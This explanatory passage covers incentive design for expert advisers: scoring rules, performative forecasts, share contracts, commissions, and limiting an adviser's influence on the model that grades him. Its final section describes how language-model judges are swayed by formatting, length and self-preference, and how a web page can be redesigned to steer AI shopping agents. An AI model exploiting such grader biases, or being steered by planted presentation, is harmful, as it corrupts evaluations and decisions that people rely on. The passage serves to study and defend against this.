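This gets around Othman and Sandholm's result without a bonus for success, so the firm doesn't have to reveal its objective. Hudson has in mind AI systems that only make predictions, and for which it would be hard to write down everything people want. In a toy environment, training models on the difference in scores prevented them from learning to manipulate the choice and removed manipulation they had already learned.

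The figure for the rejected option remains unreliable. In the migration example, both forecasters could report anything from 0 to just under 0.6 for patching, and neither could profit by exposing the other.

Hudson's main results also assume that both forecasters know the same true probabilities. Suppose migration has a 0.05 chance of success, but only the first forecaster knows this, and the second sincerely reports 0.6. Under the optimistic rule, the firm migrates when it would have done better to patch, and the first forecaster expects to gain 0.30 from his rival's mistake. The firm ignores his honest report because it is the less optimistic of the two. Averaging the reports would not help, since the average, 0.325, is still well above 0.1. A firm that hires two forecasters for this purpose should therefore give them the same files and access to its system.

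### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the outcome after the firm has made its choice. Suppose the firm is committed to migrating and publishes the specialist's forecast, q. Its staff work harder on a project they expect to succeed, so the true chance of success becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. If he reports 0.4, the chance is also 0.4. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a fixed point, meaning that it still matches the expert's beliefs after he has made it.

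Under the quadratic rule, his best report is 0, even though he knows that forecast is wrong. It disheartens the staff and lowers the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2, but his expected score is −0.20, compared with −0.24 if he reports 0.4. The error is much smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the chance of success were 0.32 + 0.2q, which has the same fixed point, he would report 0.37 and the true chance would be 0.39.

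Other scoring rules have the same problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, some pattern of influence makes another report score better. In their simulations, prediction errors often exceeded 5 to 10%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this.

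For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point, provided that the forecast's influence is bounded. One such rule pays

e^(kq)(1 + k(1 − q)) for a success and e^(kq)(1 − kq) for a failure.

This is a proper scoring rule for any positive k, and in the example it makes the specialist's report exceed the true chance of success by 0.5/k. With k = 10, he reports 0.5 and the true chance is 0.45. With k = 50, he reports 0.42 and the true chance is 0.41. But raising k also makes the penalties for misreporting extremely uneven. Even with k = 10, a small misreport costs him about 3,000 times as much near 0.9 as near 0.1. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee reports close to a fixed point.

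A forecaster who ignores his own influence does better here. Suppose he starts at 0.5, sees that the true chance is 0.45, reports that, and keeps revising in the same way. His reports will approach 0.4. The firm cannot rely on the specialist to ignore an influence he can profit from, so it should, if possible, keep the forecast from the people whose behaviour the forecast would change. If only the finance department sees it, the staff cannot react to it and the ordinary quadratic rule works again.

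### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends mainly on whether the firm can randomise and whether it needs a reliable figure for the options it rejects.

| Situation | Remedy | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One adviser, and the firm won't randomise** | Quadratic score plus a bonus for success | The firm can say in advance what each outcome is worth | No reliable figure for the rejected option |
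| **One adviser, and the firm needs a figure for every option** | Random choice, with each score divided by the probability of the action taken (Chen and colleagues) | The firm obeys the draw, and the adviser can bear large swings in pay | The firm sometimes takes the worse option |
| **The firm won't randomise but can test the options first** | Pay for predictions of sealed test results (Wang and Pfeiffer) | The tests reflect what the adviser knows | Weaker incentives, and no reward for knowledge the tests miss |
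| **The firm won't randomise but can hire two forecasters** | Pay each the difference in scores (Hudson) | Both have the same information | If they don't, the firm may follow the less informed one |
| **The adviser profits from one of the options** | Deduct that profit when the firm takes the option, and add one of the remedies above (Boutilier) | The firm knows roughly how large the profit is | Some misreporting when the options are nearly tied |
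| **The forecast would change the outcome** | Keep it from the people who would react to it | They can't infer it from what the firm does | The firm can't use the forecast to motivate or warn them |

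## Paying for recommendations

A firm that only needs to know which option is best can pay a specialist for the recommendation itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the firm always follows the recommendation, and work out which payment formulas give the specialist no reason to recommend a worse option or to mispredict the best option's result.

### What the payment can reward

A single probability fully describes an option's prospects if the system can only work or fail, but not if there are three or more possible results. Suppose a system can end up fully working (worth 100), half working (worth 50) or not working (worth 0). An option that is certain to leave it half working has the same expected value as one with an even chance of leaving it fully working or not working, but a firm might well want to know which it is getting.

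The firm cannot pay for that knowledge without giving the specialist a reason to recommend the worse option. Suppose an honest specialist earned more from a certain 50 than from a gamble with an even chance of success and the same expected value. If the gamble's chance of success rose very slightly above one half, the gamble would become the better option, but he would still earn more by recommending the certain 50. To prevent this, the firm has to pay him the same, on average, for honest reports on any two options with the same expected value.

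So he cannot lose by misreporting anything except the expected value. Take a group of options that are all worth 50 on average but differ in their chance of ending up half working. Suppose he would lose by reporting a 40% chance when the truth is 30%. His expected pay for any fixed report changes linearly with the true probability. For the 40% report, it equals the honest pay when the truth is 40% and is lower than the honest pay when the truth is 30%, so it must be higher than the honest pay when the truth is 50%. He would then gain by reporting 40% when the truth is 50%. A formula avoids this only if such misreports do not reduce his expected pay.

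Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, the payment can strictly reward the best recommendation and a correct expected value, but nothing else about the chances of different outcomes. The firm can still ask how likely the system is to end up dead, but the specialist has no financial reason to answer carefully. If the firm especially fears that outcome, it should give the outcome a lower value in the stated objective, so that the fear affects the recommendation.

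### Shares in the project

Let y be 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the expected value of y that the specialist reports for the option he recommends. One formula that works pays him

m·y − m²/2.

This is half of the last section's quadratic score with a bonus for success, so he again does best to report the true probability and recommend the option most likely to succeed.

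| Report | Pay if the system works | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Migrate, 0.6 (honest)** | 0.42 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Migrate, 0.9 (overclaiming)** | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.135 |
| **Patch, 0.1 (honest about the worse option)** | 0.095 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

The formula amounts to selling the specialist shares in the project. A share pays 1 if the system works. The price per share equals the fraction of a share he already holds, so it starts at 0 and reaches 0.4 when he holds 0.4 of a share. If he thinks the system has a 0.6 chance of working, he values a share at 0.6 and stops buying when the price reaches that, at 0.6 of a share. He has then spent 0.18 on a holding he values at 0.36. Buying another 0.3 of a share would cost him an average of 0.75 per share, so he would expect to lose 0.045 on it.

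The adviser's purchase reveals his estimate, and owning shares makes him want the project to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some edge cases, every suitable payment scheme works this way. The firm initially gives the adviser some shares and may let him buy or sell more at prices that rise with his holding. The price list is the same whichever option he recommends, and his holding can never fall below zero.

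The simplest version gives him a fixed share and offers no more for sale. This rewards him for recommending the right option but not for estimating its chance of success accurately. Combining a fixed share with the price list is often better, because the price list alone gives little incentive when every option is poor. If the best option has a 0.1 chance of success and the next has 0.05, recommending the wrong one costs him 0.00375 units, or 3.75 dollars at 1,000 dollars per unit. If the firm also gives him half a share free, the mistake costs him another 25 dollars.

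### When the firm will learn something first

The firm may learn next year's budget before it acts. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the specialist then recommends an option for each thing the firm might learn and predicts what the firm will learn.

Suppose he puts the chance of an ample budget at 0.75. With an ample budget, migrating is the better option and would succeed with probability 0.6. With a tight budget, migrating would succeed with probability 0.05 and patching with probability 0.1. He recommends migrating if the budget is ample and patching if it is tight. The firm sells him two kinds of share. One pays 1 if the budget is ample and the system works, so he values it at 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The other pays 1 if the budget is tight and the system works, so he values it at 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. He buys some of each, so he wants the firm to choose well in both cases.

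A separate quadratic score rewards his prediction of the budget, so the firm can divide 0.45 by 0.75 to recover the 0.6. His incentive for the tight budget is weak because he owns only 0.025 of a share that pays in that case, so the firm should give him some of those shares free. The firm must also be able to prove what it learned, since his pay depends on it.

A firm that uses this method has less need to reject recommendations because it follows the one that matches what it has learned. It therefore no longer has to overrule the specialist when its budget is tight.

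### Several advisers

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who thinks the price is too high can short-sell, meaning he sells shares he doesn't own, and profit if the event doesn't happen. This is harmless if he can't affect the event, but an adviser can, by influencing what the firm does. Suppose the first adviser has put the chance of a successful migration at 0.8, and the second thinks it is 0.6. If the second could short-sell a share at 0.8, he would expect to gain 0.2 if the firm migrated, but 0.7 if he persuaded it to patch instead, which he thinks has a 0.1 chance of success.

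Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore conclude that no adviser may profit from the project's failure. If the firm gives the second adviser shares at the start, he can disagree by selling some of them. He still wants the firm to succeed because he keeps the rest.

The firm also cannot pay advisers according to how far they change its mind. An adviser who overturns the firm's plans must earn the same on average as one who merely confirms them, if their recommendations have the same expected value. Even an adviser with nothing to add would be paid. As a remedy, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each adviser's stake beforehand, according to how much his kind of information is usually worth to the firm.

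These limits apply when there is no restriction on what an adviser might know. They can loosen when he cannot affect the choice. If one expert has established beyond doubt that migrating is best, the firm can use an ordinary quadratic score to pay a second expert for predicting how the migration will go, because the second expert cannot steer the firm toward a more predictable option.

### What to pay when the firm says no

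Shares work as long as the firm follows the recommendation. The contract also has to specify what happens if the specialist recommends migrating and reports 0.6 but the firm patches anyway, and the obvious answers have drawbacks.

The firm could settle his shares on the option it actually took. He would then expect to lose 0.12 if the firm ignored his honest advice. If he expected the firm to ignore his advice one time in five, he would report 0.5 instead of 0.6, because his shares would depend on both options.

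If the firm could reject a recommendation by cancelling the contract and paying nothing, the adviser would favour recommendations that the firm is likely to accept. Suppose it would accept a plan with a 0.6 chance of success 60% of the time, and a more familiar plan with a 0.5 chance 90% of the time. He would expect 0.108 from recommending the better plan and 0.1125 from recommending the worse one.

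A flat fee for rejected advice has the opposite problem. If the fee is 0.05, a specialist whose best option has a 0.1 chance of success expects to earn 0.005 by recommending it, so he would rather propose something absurd, have it rejected and collect the fee.

Della Penna gives a payment that avoids all this when the relevant facts come out whatever the firm does. Let α be the recommended action, Y the facts that emerge later, and v(α, Y) the value to the firm of taking that action given those facts. The decision-value score pays the adviser

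v(α, Y),

whether or not the firm followed him. In the earlier case where the specialist recommended a server order of 0.7, the firm ordered 0.6 and the right amount was 0.63, he would get minus his own squared error, −0.0049, plus any fixed fee. He doesn't care whether the firm will accept his advice, so he has no reason to shade it.

The score requires that the adviser's report cannot affect how likely each value of Y is, a condition Della Penna calls action-neutrality. The server example meets this condition if the firm's need for capacity doesn't depend on how much it orders, but not if staff would find uses for every spare server. The condition also fails for the choice between migrating and patching if the firm sees only the result of the option it takes.

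In that case the firm can test both options before it reads the report, and pay the specialist 1 if the option he recommended passed. With the unreliable tests from the last section, migration passes with probability 0.53 and patching with 0.37, so he would recommend migrating. As before, the tests have to resemble the real migration and patching.

The score also assumes that the adviser has no stake in the decision. Because it depends only on the recommended action, it gives him no reason to be careful with the caveats and evidence in the rest of his report.

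### A biased adviser whose claims nobody can check

Recommendations cost much more when the adviser wants a different decision than the principal does and nobody can establish afterwards who was right. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analyse this case in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*. The principal can commit to a payment for each message, but after hearing the message she takes whatever action looks best to her. Payments cannot be negative, and they cannot depend on the true state because no third party could verify it.

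Their main example is the server problem, in which the right order is x and the specialist wants x + b. Money is measured in the same units as the squared losses.

The firm can buy the whole truth. If it believes a report r, it orders r and pays t(r). The specialist then gets

−(r − x − b)² + t(r).

Near the truth, the adviser gains 2b per unit of exaggeration, so the payment must fall by 2b for each unit his report rises. The cheapest payment that does this without going negative is t(r) = 2b(1 − r). His payoff is then −(r − x)² plus terms he cannot affect, so he reports x exactly. The firm pays b on average. Ottaviani derived the same payment and noted that delegating without payment is better.

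With b = 0.1, the firm pays 0.1 on average for perfect information. It would lose only 0.083 by ordering 0.5 without asking anyone.

Full revelation is a bad bargain even when the bias is small, because paying for the truth about high values of x raises the payments needed for the truth about all lower values. Suppose the firm stops paying for exact reports above 0.9 and instead accepts the unpaid message "above 0.9", after which it orders 0.95. When x is exactly 0.9, the specialist wants 1. He loses 0.0025 if he sends the vague message and 0.01 if he reports 0.9, so a payment of 0.0075 is enough to make him report truthfully. The original contract paid 0.02 for that report. The firm can therefore cut 0.0125 from the payment for every report below 0.9.

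In total it saves about 0.012 on payments and loses less than 0.0001 from not knowing exactly where x lies in the top tenth. Krishna and Morgan prove that a small change of this kind is always an improvement, even without squared losses and a uniform distribution, so a contract that reveals everything is never optimal.

Under the best contract when b is 0.1, the specialist reports x exactly if it is below 0.2 and earns between 0.01 and 0.05, with higher pay for lower reports. He says "medium" if x is between 0.2 and 0.4 and "high" if it is above 0.4, and he earns nothing for either message.

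The firm could make the vague messages more informative by paying for them, but the payments would cost more than the improvement was worth. If it paid 0.004 for "medium", he would use that message up to 0.41 instead of 0.40. This slight gain in information would be worth 0.0008 to the firm. But the firm would also have to add about 0.004 to the payment for every exact report, or he would say "medium" instead. It would then pay the extra amount whenever x was below 0.41, which would cost 0.0016 on average. Krishna and Morgan prove for this uniform case that the best contract never pays for imprecise information, and that it pays for exact reports at most a quarter of the time.

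The firm's losses at b = 0.1, including what it pays the specialist, are these.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| **Paying for the whole truth** | 0.100 |
| **Ordering 0.5 without asking** | 0.083 |
| **Unpaid advice** | 0.031 |
| **Best contract if the firm keeps the decision** | 0.025 |
| **Full delegation, unpaid** | 0.010 |
| **Delegation with a cap of 0.9, unpaid** | 0.0087 |
| **Best contract if the firm can also commit to the order** | 0.0085 |

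A firm that can commit to letting the specialist order up to a cap gets nearly all the possible benefit without paying him anything. If it cannot commit, paying for advice helps a little. Krishna and Morgan find that paying for advice while keeping the decision beats full delegation only when the specialist's bias exceeds 0.244. In the published version, they conclude that a contract improves most on unpaid advice when the bias is moderate, because unpaid advice is already good when the bias is small, and honesty is too expensive when the bias is very large.

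### The assumptions behind the two results

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model the firm can reward honesty with tiny payments, but in Krishna and Morgan's complete honesty costs more than it is worth. Three assumptions account for most of this difference.

The amount the firm must pay depends partly on whether the facts later become known. Suppose that in the server example everyone will learn x a year later. The firm can promise the specialist slightly more than 0.01 if his report was exactly right and nothing otherwise. The most he could gain by lying is 0.01, the square of his bias, so he tells the truth. The firm now pays about 0.01 for the whole truth instead of 0.1. This works only if he knows x exactly. If he has only an estimate, the firm needs a payment that shrinks gradually as his error grows.

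The adviser's own interests matter as well, even when the result is visible. Suppose the specialist values migration work at 20, a working system is worth 100 to the firm, and the chance of success is 0.3 for migrating and 0.4 for patching. Even if he held the entire project, recommending patching would gain him an expected 10 but lose him work he values at 20, so no share is large enough to make him recommend it. If the chances were 0.1 and 0.6, a share of just over 40% would be enough. The firm would do better to deduct 20 from his pay whenever it migrates, as in Boutilier's remedy for the forecaster with a kickback, and then use small shares.

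The remaining assumption, which economists call limited liability, is that the adviser never has to pay the firm. Ottaviani also considers an adviser who signs before learning x and can afford to pay. The firm can then lower the whole payment schedule by a fixed amount without changing his incentives. By threatening to order 0.5 if he refuses to sign, the firm can get him to accept a contract under which he pays it 0.083 on average and still reports x exactly.

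Full revelation is then the best contract for a firm that keeps the decision. With squared losses, vague messages hurt both sides equally, so a firm that can recover its payments through an upfront charge gains nothing from them. (Krishna and Morgan claim in a footnote to their working paper that full revelation would still not be optimal if the adviser only had to be willing to sign beforehand, but in this quadratic case it is.) Few consultants would pay a client to advise it, so limited liability is usually the realistic assumption.

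### When information costs the adviser something

A tiny share is enough to get an honest recommendation from a neutral specialist who already knows the answer, but not to persuade him to spend two weeks finding it. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how large the share should be if the principal doesn't know, and never learns, what research is possible or what it costs.

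They measure a contract by its regret, which is how far the firm falls short of what it could earn if it knew everything the experts know and could order research at cost. Suppose research would raise the expected value of the firm's decision by 40, and the specialist gets a share s of any improvement over what the firm would have earned without him. He does the research only if it costs him less than 40s. The firm's regret is largest either when the research is free, because the firm gives away 40s unnecessarily, or when it costs just over 40s, because he doesn't do it and the firm misses out on a net gain of almost 40 − 40s.

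| Specialist's share | Regret if research is free | Regret if research costs slightly too much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 |

The safest share for one expert is therefore one half. With n experts, each should get 1/(n + 1), and the firm's regret can reach n/(n + 1) of the value of the best research. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other kind of contract has a lower worst-case regret.

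That guarantee is weak. With three experts, the firm gives away three quarters of the gain and may still get no useful research. The shares are large because the firm knows nothing about the costs, so the result is a reason to learn about them before signing, not to give every consultant half. A firm that knows the research is cheap can offer much less.

Even partial knowledge changes the best shares. Suppose the firm knows that all three experts can do the same research at the same cost. Under a further assumption about how their findings combine, the best shares are about 35%, 18% and 12%. The shares differ even though the experts are identical, because it is better to give one expert enough to justify expensive research than to give all three too little. The firm's worst-case regret falls from 75% to 65% of the value of the best research.

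Fixed shares have another advantage when research is costly. In the earlier example, further tests would move the chance of a successful migration from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.3 without changing the firm's choice. A specialist with a fixed share gains nothing from these tests. One who buys shares on the price list would expect to earn 0.225 units with the tests instead of 0.18 without them, because he can buy more shares after good news and fewer after bad. At 1,000 dollars per unit, he would spend up to 45 dollars on the tests. The price list is therefore worth using only if the firm needs the estimate for something other than this choice, such as its budget.

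A firm needs to know a lot about an expert's costs to set the stakes correctly, and *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* treats this as an argument for employing experts permanently instead of hiring consultants. A firm that has watched its own engineer run tests for five years has a much better idea of what another test costs.

### Commissions from third parties

Often someone other than the client pays the adviser. Banks and insurers pay brokers for each product they sell, and drug companies have given doctors gifts and consulting fees. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) study two suppliers, A and B, who use such payments to compete for an adviser's recommendation.

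The adviser believes that product A suits the customer with probability q and that B does with probability 1 − q. He gets a commission on whichever product the customer buys. He is also better off by an amount w if the product suits the customer, because of possible fines, his reputation or his conscience. He recommends A whenever

q > ½ − (A's commission − B's commission)/(2w).

Only the difference between the commissions affects what he recommends. If both suppliers pay 50, he recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer, just as he would without commissions. If w is 10 and A pays 2 more than B, he recommends A whenever q is above 0.4.

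That bias can even be efficient. Suppose a product is worth 100 to a customer it suits and 40 to one it doesn't, and A costs 12 less to supply than B. For a customer with q = 0.45, B is worth only 6 more on average, so the total gain is larger if the customer gets A. The commission gives the adviser a reason to consider supply costs, which he otherwise wouldn't have.

This explains why Inderst and Ottaviani warn that compulsory disclosure can backfire. Disclosure lowers both suppliers' commissions, but it lowers the cheaper supplier's commission more. If the adviser cares a lot about suitability, that supplier already sells too little, and disclosure reduces its sales further. If he cares little, that supplier sells too much, and disclosure helps. Disclosure also reduces the adviser's incentive to become better informed, because suppliers pass on less of the value of good advice to him.

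Efficiency here includes the suppliers' profits, but a principal usually cares only about her own objective. If A's lower cost doesn't lower the price she pays, the adviser's bias towards A only gives her a less suitable product.

Whether she understands the adviser's incentives also matters. In *How (not) to pay for advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) find that commissions can effectively motivate advisers to learn which product suits each customer when customers are wary, but that suppliers can exploit customers who naively believe the advice is unbiased. The firm in the migration example can protect itself by asking what the platform vendor pays the specialist and deducting that amount from his fee if it migrates. Alternatively, it can pay him an equal amount if it patches, which costs more but works on the same principle as equal commissions.

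### Risk and limited liability

Shares expose the adviser to risk, which can distort his estimate and his recommendation. Suppose a specialist values uncertain pay at its average minus its variance. On the price list above, he would buy fewer shares in a migration with a 0.6 chance of success, and so report 0.41. If another option were certain to restore 55% of the system's value, he would recommend that instead, although migrating is better for the firm.

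Smaller payments largely solve this, because the variance of the payments falls faster than their average. If the firm divided all the payments by ten, the adviser would recommend migrating and report 0.57. But he would also do less research, so the firm cannot use the same contract to fully protect a cautious adviser and motivate an expensive investigation.

Limited liability is easier to deal with if the firm is willing to spend more. On the price list, the specialist loses at most 0.5, when he reports 1 and the system fails. A fixed fee of 0.5 covers this loss without affecting his incentives, but people with nothing to offer would also accept the fee. A free share of y also never falls below zero. A share of the improvement over what the firm would have earned without advice can be negative, so a specialist whose research turns up bad news may want to withdraw.

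| Situation | Contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral adviser, visible result, and the firm wants a recommendation and an estimate** | Shares at rising prices | No reward for anything beyond the expected value |
| **The adviser must do research at an unknown cost** | A fixed share of the improvement | The share may have to be large |
| **The firm will learn something before acting** | A recommendation for each case, with shares that pay only in that case | The firm must prove what it learned |
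| **The firm may reject the advice, but the facts come out anyway** | Decision-value score | Fails if the report can affect those facts |
| **Biased adviser, and nobody can check the facts** | Delegation with a cap; if the firm cannot commit to that, payment for exact reports in the low range only | Some information is lost or the decision is slightly wrong |
| **A third party pays the adviser** | Deduct the commission or match it, and add one of the contracts above | The firm must know how large it is |
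| **The adviser dislikes risk** | The same contract at lower stakes | Less research |
| **The adviser cannot pay if the project fails** | A fixed fee on top, or free shares | Costs more and attracts people with nothing to offer |

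## Keeping advisers from influencing how they are graded

The payment formulas in the last two sections assume that someone records fairly whether the system works or which option passes a test. An adviser who can influence that record can earn more without giving better advice. The firm pays for his report's effect on its decision. But the report can also affect the evaluation label (the outcome, audit result or judgment that sets his pay), and the firm has to prevent that.

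Della Penna starts from an arrangement that allows both. In the example of providers competing for a migration contract, a single language model reads the reports, picks a provider, later judges whether the work succeeded, explains the result and assigns the payments. Suppose the winning report says that the migration will have succeeded "once billing works on the new platform". That milestone is sensible for planning, but if the report is still in the model's input when it grades the work, the model may adopt the milestone as its definition of success. The provider will then get full pay even if nobody can open the archive.

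To prevent this, the firm has to use the report for its decision but keep it from influencing the grading. Ignoring the report would also prevent the problem, but then the firm would have bought advice it couldn't use.

### Separating the decision from the grade

Della Penna's name for this separation is "settlement factorization". It divides the single model's work into four products.

| Product | What it contains | How a provider's own report may affect it |
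|---|---|---|
| **Official advice** | The claims, forecasts, assumptions and sources in each report | Directly |
| **Public decision record** | The chosen provider and plan, with findings on reliability, budget and risk | Through the official advice |
| **Evaluation label, one per provider** | A result based on hidden tests, system logs, the client's acceptance, a later audit or other providers' reports | Only through the decision |
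| **Written explanation** | An account of the decision, with its sources | Only through the decision record and the sources |

The firm sees the result of only the option it takes, so the label can depend on the decision. This problem requires one of the earlier remedies for steering. But once the decision is fixed, changing the provider's report must not change the probability of any grade.

The explanation is written last and plays no part in the decision. If a model wrote it independently of the decision, it could justify one that the firm never made. Della Penna suggests measuring how often the decision can be worked out from the explanation alone.

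Even when the decision and the grade use separate prompts, the provider can influence the grader if the grader receives the report, a summary the provider wrote, or success criteria the provider can change. Two calls to the same model may also share biases. A firm that hires a human engineer to grade the work faces a similar problem if the engineer has read the provider's sales pitch or uses the provider's acceptance tests.

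Software engineers use a similar separation to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in documents. They let untrusted text supply data but not commands. An adviser's report needs a looser rule, because the firm wants the report to change its decision.

### What leakage costs

The separation will rarely be perfect. Della Penna compares the label used with a reference label that the adviser's own report cannot influence once the decision is fixed. The leakage, ε, is the most that the probability of any result differs between the two labels. If the reference label would favour patching 70% of the time and the actual label favours it 60%, the leakage is 0.1.

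Suppose the firm again tests both options before it reads the specialist's report. The label is the option that did better, and the specialist gets 1 if he recommended it and 0 otherwise. He believes that patching did better with probability 0.7, so honestly recommending patching earns him 0.4 more on average than recommending migration. But he also makes a profit worth 0.1 if the firm migrates on his advice.

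If a language model interprets the test results, then in the worst case leakage reduces by ε the probability that the model favours patching and raises by ε the probability that it favours migration.

| Leakage ε | Expected pay for recommending patching | Expected pay for recommending migration, plus the profit | Better for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | Patching |
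| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | Patching |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | Neither |
| 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58 | Migration |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | Migration |

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let L be the payment range, the most that the label can change the pay for a given report. If leakage shifts a probability of ε from one result to another, expected pay changes by at most Lε. An honest report can therefore lose up to Lε, and a dishonest one can gain up to Lε. Let m be the score margin, the amount by which honest advice outearns the best alternative under the reference label. With leakage, the margin is still at least m − 2Lε. If D is the most that the adviser could gain outside his pay by steering the decision, faithful reporting remains best for him whenever

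m > D + 2Lε.

In the example, m is 0.4, D is 0.1 and L is 1, so the condition holds as long as ε is below 0.15.

The preprint's abstract and conclusion write γ instead of m, which can mislead readers. Its main theorem defines γ as the margin left after subtracting the adviser's outside gain, so γ would be 0.3 here. Later formulas subtract that gain, D, from γ again. Someone who used 0.3 in them would subtract the specialist's profit twice and wrongly conclude that the leakage must be below 0.10.

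Meeting the condition is enough to keep advisers honest, though some arrangements do so even when it fails. But Della Penna proves that the factor of two is the best possible for a general guarantee, and the table shows why. Every row could arise without the specialist influencing the grader, if the model always leaned towards migration whatever his report contained. He could then profit by recommending migration. Hiding the report would not solve that problem, so the firm needs a grader that is fair as well as separate.

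The guarantee is also harder to obtain than the example suggests, because m has to hold for every signal the adviser might receive and every unfaithful report he might send. If the specialist sometimes sees only a 0.55 probability that patching did better, honest advice earns him just 0.1 more in those cases, and his profit from migration cancels that even without leakage. With forecasts on a continuous scale, m is practically zero, because a tiny misreport barely reduces what he expects to earn.

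For such forecasts, the theorem can still limit the size of a profitable lie. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport of size d lowers the forecaster's expected score by d². If he has no outside interest and L is 1, he therefore cannot profit when d² exceeds 2ε. To rule out misreports above 0.1 in this way, the firm must keep leakage ε to 0.005 or less. The real harm may be smaller. In one of Della Penna's examples, an adviser shifts the probability of a fifty-fifty label by 0.1, changes his forecast to match and gains only 0.01.

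### Higher stakes and random audits

At a leakage of 0.18, the specialist earns 0.04 more in pay by recommending patching, which is less than his profit of 0.1 from migration. The firm could multiply all his payments by c. Honest advice then pays 0.04c more, so he is honest if c is above 2.5. In general, the firm needs

c(m − 2Lε) > D.

Raising the stakes works because the adviser's profit from migration stays the same while his pay for good advice rises. If a larger budget also means a larger migration contract, that profit may grow just as fast, in which case higher stakes won't help.

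Higher stakes can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they can't make up for a badly compromised grader. At a leakage of 0.20, both recommendations earn 0.50 from the grader, and multiplying both by ten leaves them equal, so no stake is large enough to outweigh the adviser's profit from migration. At 0.25, recommending migration earns 0.10 more even without that profit, so higher stakes would make bad advice more attractive.

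Random audits can fix both cases. In a share p of cases, the firm could have an engineer who hasn't seen the report interpret the test results, and pay the specialist according to the engineer's verdict. Leakage then falls to (1 − p)ε. The firm has to audit more than one case in six if the original leakage is 0.18, and more than one in four if it is 0.20. At exactly one in four, honest advice earns 0.4 more in audited cases and nothing more in the rest. The average gain is 0.1, which only equals the profit from migration.

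If the language model costs 20 dollars per case and the engineer costs 500, the average cost per case at these audit rates is just over 100 and 140 dollars, respectively. The firm can compare these costs with the price of a better-separated grader. A partial improvement in separation may guarantee nothing. Reducing leakage from 0.30 to 0.20 still leaves the specialist better off recommending migration, while any figure below 0.15 removes that incentive.

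The specialist must not be able to predict or influence which cases the firm audits. If the firm audits only reports that look suspicious, he will write reports that look ordinary. The firm should fix the audit rate beforehand and choose cases at random, independently of the reports, for example with a public source of random numbers.

### How easily model judges are swayed

The leakage a firm should expect from a language model depends partly on how strongly the model responds to presentation. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. A fair judge would have called every pair a tie, but all five models preferred the formatted answers. The gap between how often they chose formatted and plain answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and was at least 0.40 for four of them.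 Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

If ties count as half a win, a gap of 0.76 means formatting raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 88%, which would be a leakage of 0.38. By the same calculation, leakage would be at least 0.20 for four of the five models, more than the specialist's contract could tolerate. These estimates are rough, because formatting probably matters less when one answer is clearly better. Still, in a separate test where the worse answer had superficial appeal, the models failed to choose the better one between a sixth and a third of the time.

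Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their preference for formatting but did not remove it. For two models, the gap fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and from 0.68 to 0.49. A different combination of instructions raised one model's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 69.5% but slightly increased its preference for formatting. So a firm can't assume a judge is harder to exploit because it agrees with people more often.

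Soumik, who worked alone, writes in the summary of results that every model preferred concise answers, but the detailed results show that three of the five preferred padded ones. Newer models have since replaced the five that Soumik tested, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a judge that a firm would use now.

The order of the answers made almost no difference in those tests. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which covers models that judge images as well as text, found that some were still sensitive to order. They were even more sensitive to length, preferring the wordier of two answers with the same meaning, and tended to favour their own outputs. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists other risks, including a preference for a polite tone or for references to authorities, even irrelevant ones.

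A person reading the same report may not notice any manipulation, so a firm can't rely on human readers to detect it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a shopkeeper who redesigns a web page so that AI agents will buy a product, without putting off human customers. Formally, she maximises the information that the machine can use for the decision she wants, while limiting how much she reduces the information that people can use. The firm can instead test the grader by changing a report's presentation while keeping the facts, the decision and the other evidence fixed.

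Such tests can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because nobody can try every possible report. Testing each part of the grading separately can also miss leakage. Suppose one part of the grade is a fair coin toss, and another repeats that result if the adviser was honest and reverses it if he lied. Each part looks random on its own, but comparing them shows whether he lied, and a rule that combines them could reward lying.

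Della Penna therefore proposes building a limit into the system with differential privacy, a data protection standard that caps how much one person's input can change the probability of any result. If swapping the adviser's report for another could multiply the chance of any result by at most 1.1, his report could cause leakage of no more than 0.09. The firm could meet such a limit by making the grades partly random, but that also weakens the reward for good advice. Replacing half of the specialist's grades with coin tosses would halve both the leakage and the score margin, which is no better than halving his pay. Keeping his report from the grader reduces leakage without weakening that reward.

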